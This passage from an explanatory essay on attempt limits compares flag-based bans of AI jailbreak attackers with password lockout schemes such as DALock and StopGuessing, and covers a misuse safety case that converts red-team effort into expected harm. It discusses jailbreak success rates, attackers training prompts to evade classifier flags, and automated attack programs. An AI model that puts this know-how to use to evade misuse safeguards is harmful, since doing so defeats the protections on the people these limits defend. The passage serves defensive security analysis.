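Now the honest users. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless prompt in 100,000, and a typical user sends 20 prompts a day. A ban at the first flag would hit about 7% of honest users in a year. A ban at the second would hit 0.25%, and a ban at the third 0.006%, or about 60 people in a million. That makes h about three. (Security researchers and novelists would trip the classifier far more often, and they need a separate arrangement.)

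With a limit of three flags per account and a classifier that flags half of failed prompts, the provider meets the target against the attacker in the first row even if that attacker has 16 accounts. Against an attacker ten times as efficient, the provider meets the target only if the attacker has a single account. If the classifier flags only one failed prompt in ten, the same limit fails to meet the target against the more efficient attacker.

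Once p reaches 1 in 100, even a ban at the first flag is too late. In Franco's tests against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt succeeded 7.63% of the time, averaged over many kinds of request, so a provider in that position needs to do something other than lower f. It could hold back suspicious replies until a second check finishes, which lowers p. It could also check identities more carefully, which lowers *a*, or answer requests on the most dangerous topics only for verified professionals.

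The formula understates the provider's risk because it treats flags as random, when an attacker who practises on a similar classifier can learn to write prompts that rarely trigger a flag. A red team should therefore report p and d together for each method of attack.

### Charging more for suspicious guesses

An ordinary attempt limit counts every wrong password equally. *DALock* also tracks how popular each one is. Each wrong password adds one to a strike count and adds the estimated share of users who have that password to a "hit count". The system locks the account at ten strikes or when the hit count passes a second limit, Ψ. An owner who tries "JohnUsesStrongpwd" and several variations adds strikes but barely raises the hit count, while an attacker who tries a few of the most popular passwords raises it to the limit.

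A successful login resets the strikes but not the hit count, so a patient attacker can't start afresh each time. If the popularity estimates are accurate, all guesses except the last add up to at most Ψ, which gives a bound on any attacker without personal information:

chance of success ≤ Ψ + p₁,

where p₁ is the share of users with the most popular password. The recommended Ψ is between about 0.1% and 0.4%. With p₁ at about 1%, most of the remaining risk comes from the one guess that the attacker saves for last, so the scheme works best on a site that bans popular passwords.

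To estimate how popular a password is without keeping a list of everyone's passwords, the site stores approximate counts in a compact table and adds random noise, so a stolen copy reveals little about any one user. *DALock* recommends this method for sites with at least 300,000 users. For smaller sites, it recommends using a password-strength meter instead.

The evidence comes from simulations with a million users over 180 days. The simulated attacker knew exactly how popular every password was and when each owner would log in. These results use passwords from two leaks, CSDN and bfield.

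| Passwords | Limit | Accounts the attacker opened | Honest users locked out when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDN, none banned | Three strikes | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| CSDN, none banned | DALock | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| bfield, 1,000 most common banned | Three strikes | 0.536% | About 4% |
| bfield, 1,000 most common banned | DALock | 0.08% | 0.08% |

On CSDN, DALock let in about a quarter as many attackers and locked out an eighth as many owners. With a strength meter instead of the site's own password counts, attackers still opened 4.6% of the accounts, so much of the benefit depends on good estimates of password popularity. Strength meters tend to miss passwords that are popular on only one site, such as "myrockyou1", and an attacker can look for these.

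StopGuessing, a system by Tian and colleagues, keeps a score for each internet address instead of each account. A wrong password adds more to the score if it has been common among recent failures across the whole site, since honest users rarely make the same mistake as thousands of others. The system also sets a stricter limit for accounts with weak passwords. It doesn't need a list of those accounts, because it applies the limit only when someone enters the correct password, and it can then check how weak that password is. If the address's score is too high, the system reports the correct password as wrong.

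Tian and colleagues tested this on five million simulated accounts. An attacker who dropped each password after 25 uses to stay unnoticed opened fewer than a thousandth as many accounts as one who didn't try to hide. When the site also banned the 10,000 most common passwords, the attacker could get into fewer than 20 accounts, and the system wrongly blocked fewer than 100 honest users. These results depend on assumptions about traffic, including how many addresses attackers and honest users share, so Tian and colleagues published the simulator for sites to run with their own numbers. They recommend that sites start by ignoring repeated wrong passwords and protecting weak accounts more strictly.

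Neither system does much against a guesser such as KNNGuess. Edits of one person's old password are rare across the site, so they barely count toward DALock's popularity limit, and the attacker can use all ten strikes. A site that moved from three strikes to DALock would give that attacker seven more guesses. StopGuessing might even help the attacker, because it forgives failures close to the correct password as likely typos. Tian and colleagues thought an attacker's wrong guess was unlikely to be that close. That is true of someone guessing popular passwords, but KNNGuess produces near misses.

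### Pooling counts across accounts

A breadth-first attack that makes one guess at each of ten million accounts stays below the limit on every account, but adds almost ten million failures across the site. Herley and Schechter show how to measure that excess. Honest users fail at a steady rate, because millions of people make their mistakes independently. If 7% of honest requests fail, a site should see about 7.5 failures for every 100 successful logins. If it sees 20 instead, the other 12.5 must be malicious, because almost none of the successful logins belong to attackers who guess.

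The estimate becomes more precise as traffic grows. With 100,000 honest requests, the measured failure rate falls within 0.16 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. With ten million, it falls within 0.016 points, or about 1,600 requests. An attack of ten million guesses would be obvious, while one of a thousand would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

A site can also measure failures per login for each hour, browser or range of addresses. The groups with the fewest failures per login show what honest traffic looks like, so the site can judge how suspicious the others are. It can then tighten its limits during an attack and relax them afterwards, which it couldn't do with a fixed limit.

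Pooling works best against attackers who fail many times for each success. Herley and Schechter assume that malicious logins rarely succeed, and they exclude attackers who reuse stolen passwords. A program that gets into a fifth of accounts within ten guesses each produces far fewer failures for each account it opens, so pooling will detect it later or not at all.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

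For AI models, the hardest step is choosing T, because the harm from one dangerous answer is very uncertain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set the target in terms of harm instead. Its example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need weeks of help from a model to do large-scale damage.

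The developer first collects a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered for the time spent. Banning accounts would waste the red team's time, so the system instead notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

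The next step converts time into risk. Let E(r) be the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, and Q the number of requests a novice can make use of per day. With an unrestricted model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. The expected damage per year is the number of people who try, times the damage if one succeeds, times the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep going. Subtracting the damage expected with no AI model at all gives the amount the model adds.

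The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year try, each needs 100 answers and can use five a day, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. With an unrestricted model, getting the answers takes 20 days. If half of the people persist that long, the expected damage is $500 million a year. If safeguards add a day per answer, it takes 120 days. If only 5% persist that long, the expected damage falls to $50 million a year because more people give up before they finish.

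Clymer and colleagues define a red team as a collection of people, though those people may use other AI models. Suppose a program does the work instead and gets past the safeguards ten times as fast. The whole project then takes 30 days, and if 40% of people persist that long, the expected damage is back up to $400 million. Patience hardly matters when the novice can leave a program running overnight, so a better measure of effort would be the number of flagged prompts, accounts and dollars an attack uses. An automated attack still needs those, and if getting a new verified account takes two days, a faster program doesn't shorten the wait.

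The safety case also relies on red-teamers being more skilled than the average novice. When attacks depend on human skill, a developer can easily ensure this by hiring experts. But a novice who downloads a strong attack program immediately gains its full capability, so the developer has to test with a program at least as good as any that a novice could obtain for $30,000.

Another condition is that the developer doesn't train on the red team's attacks, apart from routine patching. That rules out using GPT-Red to test models that OpenAI has trained against it.

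A program does have advantages over human testers. Clymer and colleagues worry that contractors will get bored, or will hold back because they own shares in the company. They suggest paying bonuses and removing people who perform much worse than the others. A program can test every day without either problem, which suits their recommendation to keep evaluating for as long as the model is in use.

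Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems fair. The calculation doesn't suit harms that take only a few answers to cause, because the attacker would finish before the developer could respond. Still, it requires developers to write down their assumptions about attackers, which setting a limit of f flags alone does not.

### When to measure again

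A new attack method is the most obvious reason to repeat the calculation. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team watches social media for new jailbreaks and buys them on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the target, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the target, so a one-month deadline is short enough. The deadline is arbitrary, and each developer would need to run the simulation with its own numbers.

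New leaked data can suddenly change a success curve, even if nobody builds a better guessing program. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) searched two decades of leaks for accounts at their own university and guessed the passwords of 32.0% of the accounts they matched. Lowering the attempt limit would come too late to protect those users. A service that finds its users in a new leak should check whether the leaked passwords or simple edits of them still work, and require the affected users to change their passwords.

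The target changes too. An updated AI model may refuse more requests but also gain tools that give attackers new openings, and a new face matcher has different weak spots. A provider can rerun its standard attacks before each release. Chip makers rarely have that option once a card has been issued, so they need a larger margin from the start or a design that replaces its keys often.

### What stricter limits cost

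Anyone can use a lockout rule to lock someone else out. To block a million accounts, an attacker needs three million wrong passwords under a three-strike rule and 100 million under a limit of 100. DALock makes sabotage easier still on a site that hasn't banned popular passwords, because a single guess at the most popular one, with a share of about 1%, exceeds the recommended Ψ. Tian and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 126 of 150 websites still accepted a login after 100 failed attempts, and they suggest fear of sabotage may be one reason.

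A site can reduce this risk by counting failures separately for each combination of account and internet address. A stranger's guesses then don't count against the owner, who usually has a different address. But an attacker with a botnet gets a fresh set of guesses from every address, so *DALock* presents this as a tradeoff. Recognising devices that have logged in before is a better compromise for most sites, since the owner can still get in from a laptop they've used before while everyone else faces the strict limit.

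Account bans by AI providers have a similar weakness when many people share one account. Unless a company sends the provider an identifier for each user, a malicious customer could use the company's chatbot to send prompts that the provider flags, until the provider cuts off the whole company.

Testing with strong attackers is also expensive, and few companies could afford to train one on the scale of GPT-Red. A program that can reveal a safe limit can also break systems that haven't adopted that limit, so its owner has to guard the program closely. The data are just as sensitive. Tian and colleagues point out that testing a login defence realistically would require a record of real attempts with the passwords in readable form, which nobody could safely share.

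Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many pessimistic assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. A tenfold margin at each step of a three-step calculation produces a thousandfold margin overall, which would make almost any limit too strict for honest users. It is better to use realistic estimates throughout and apply one margin at the end, where everyone can see how large it is.
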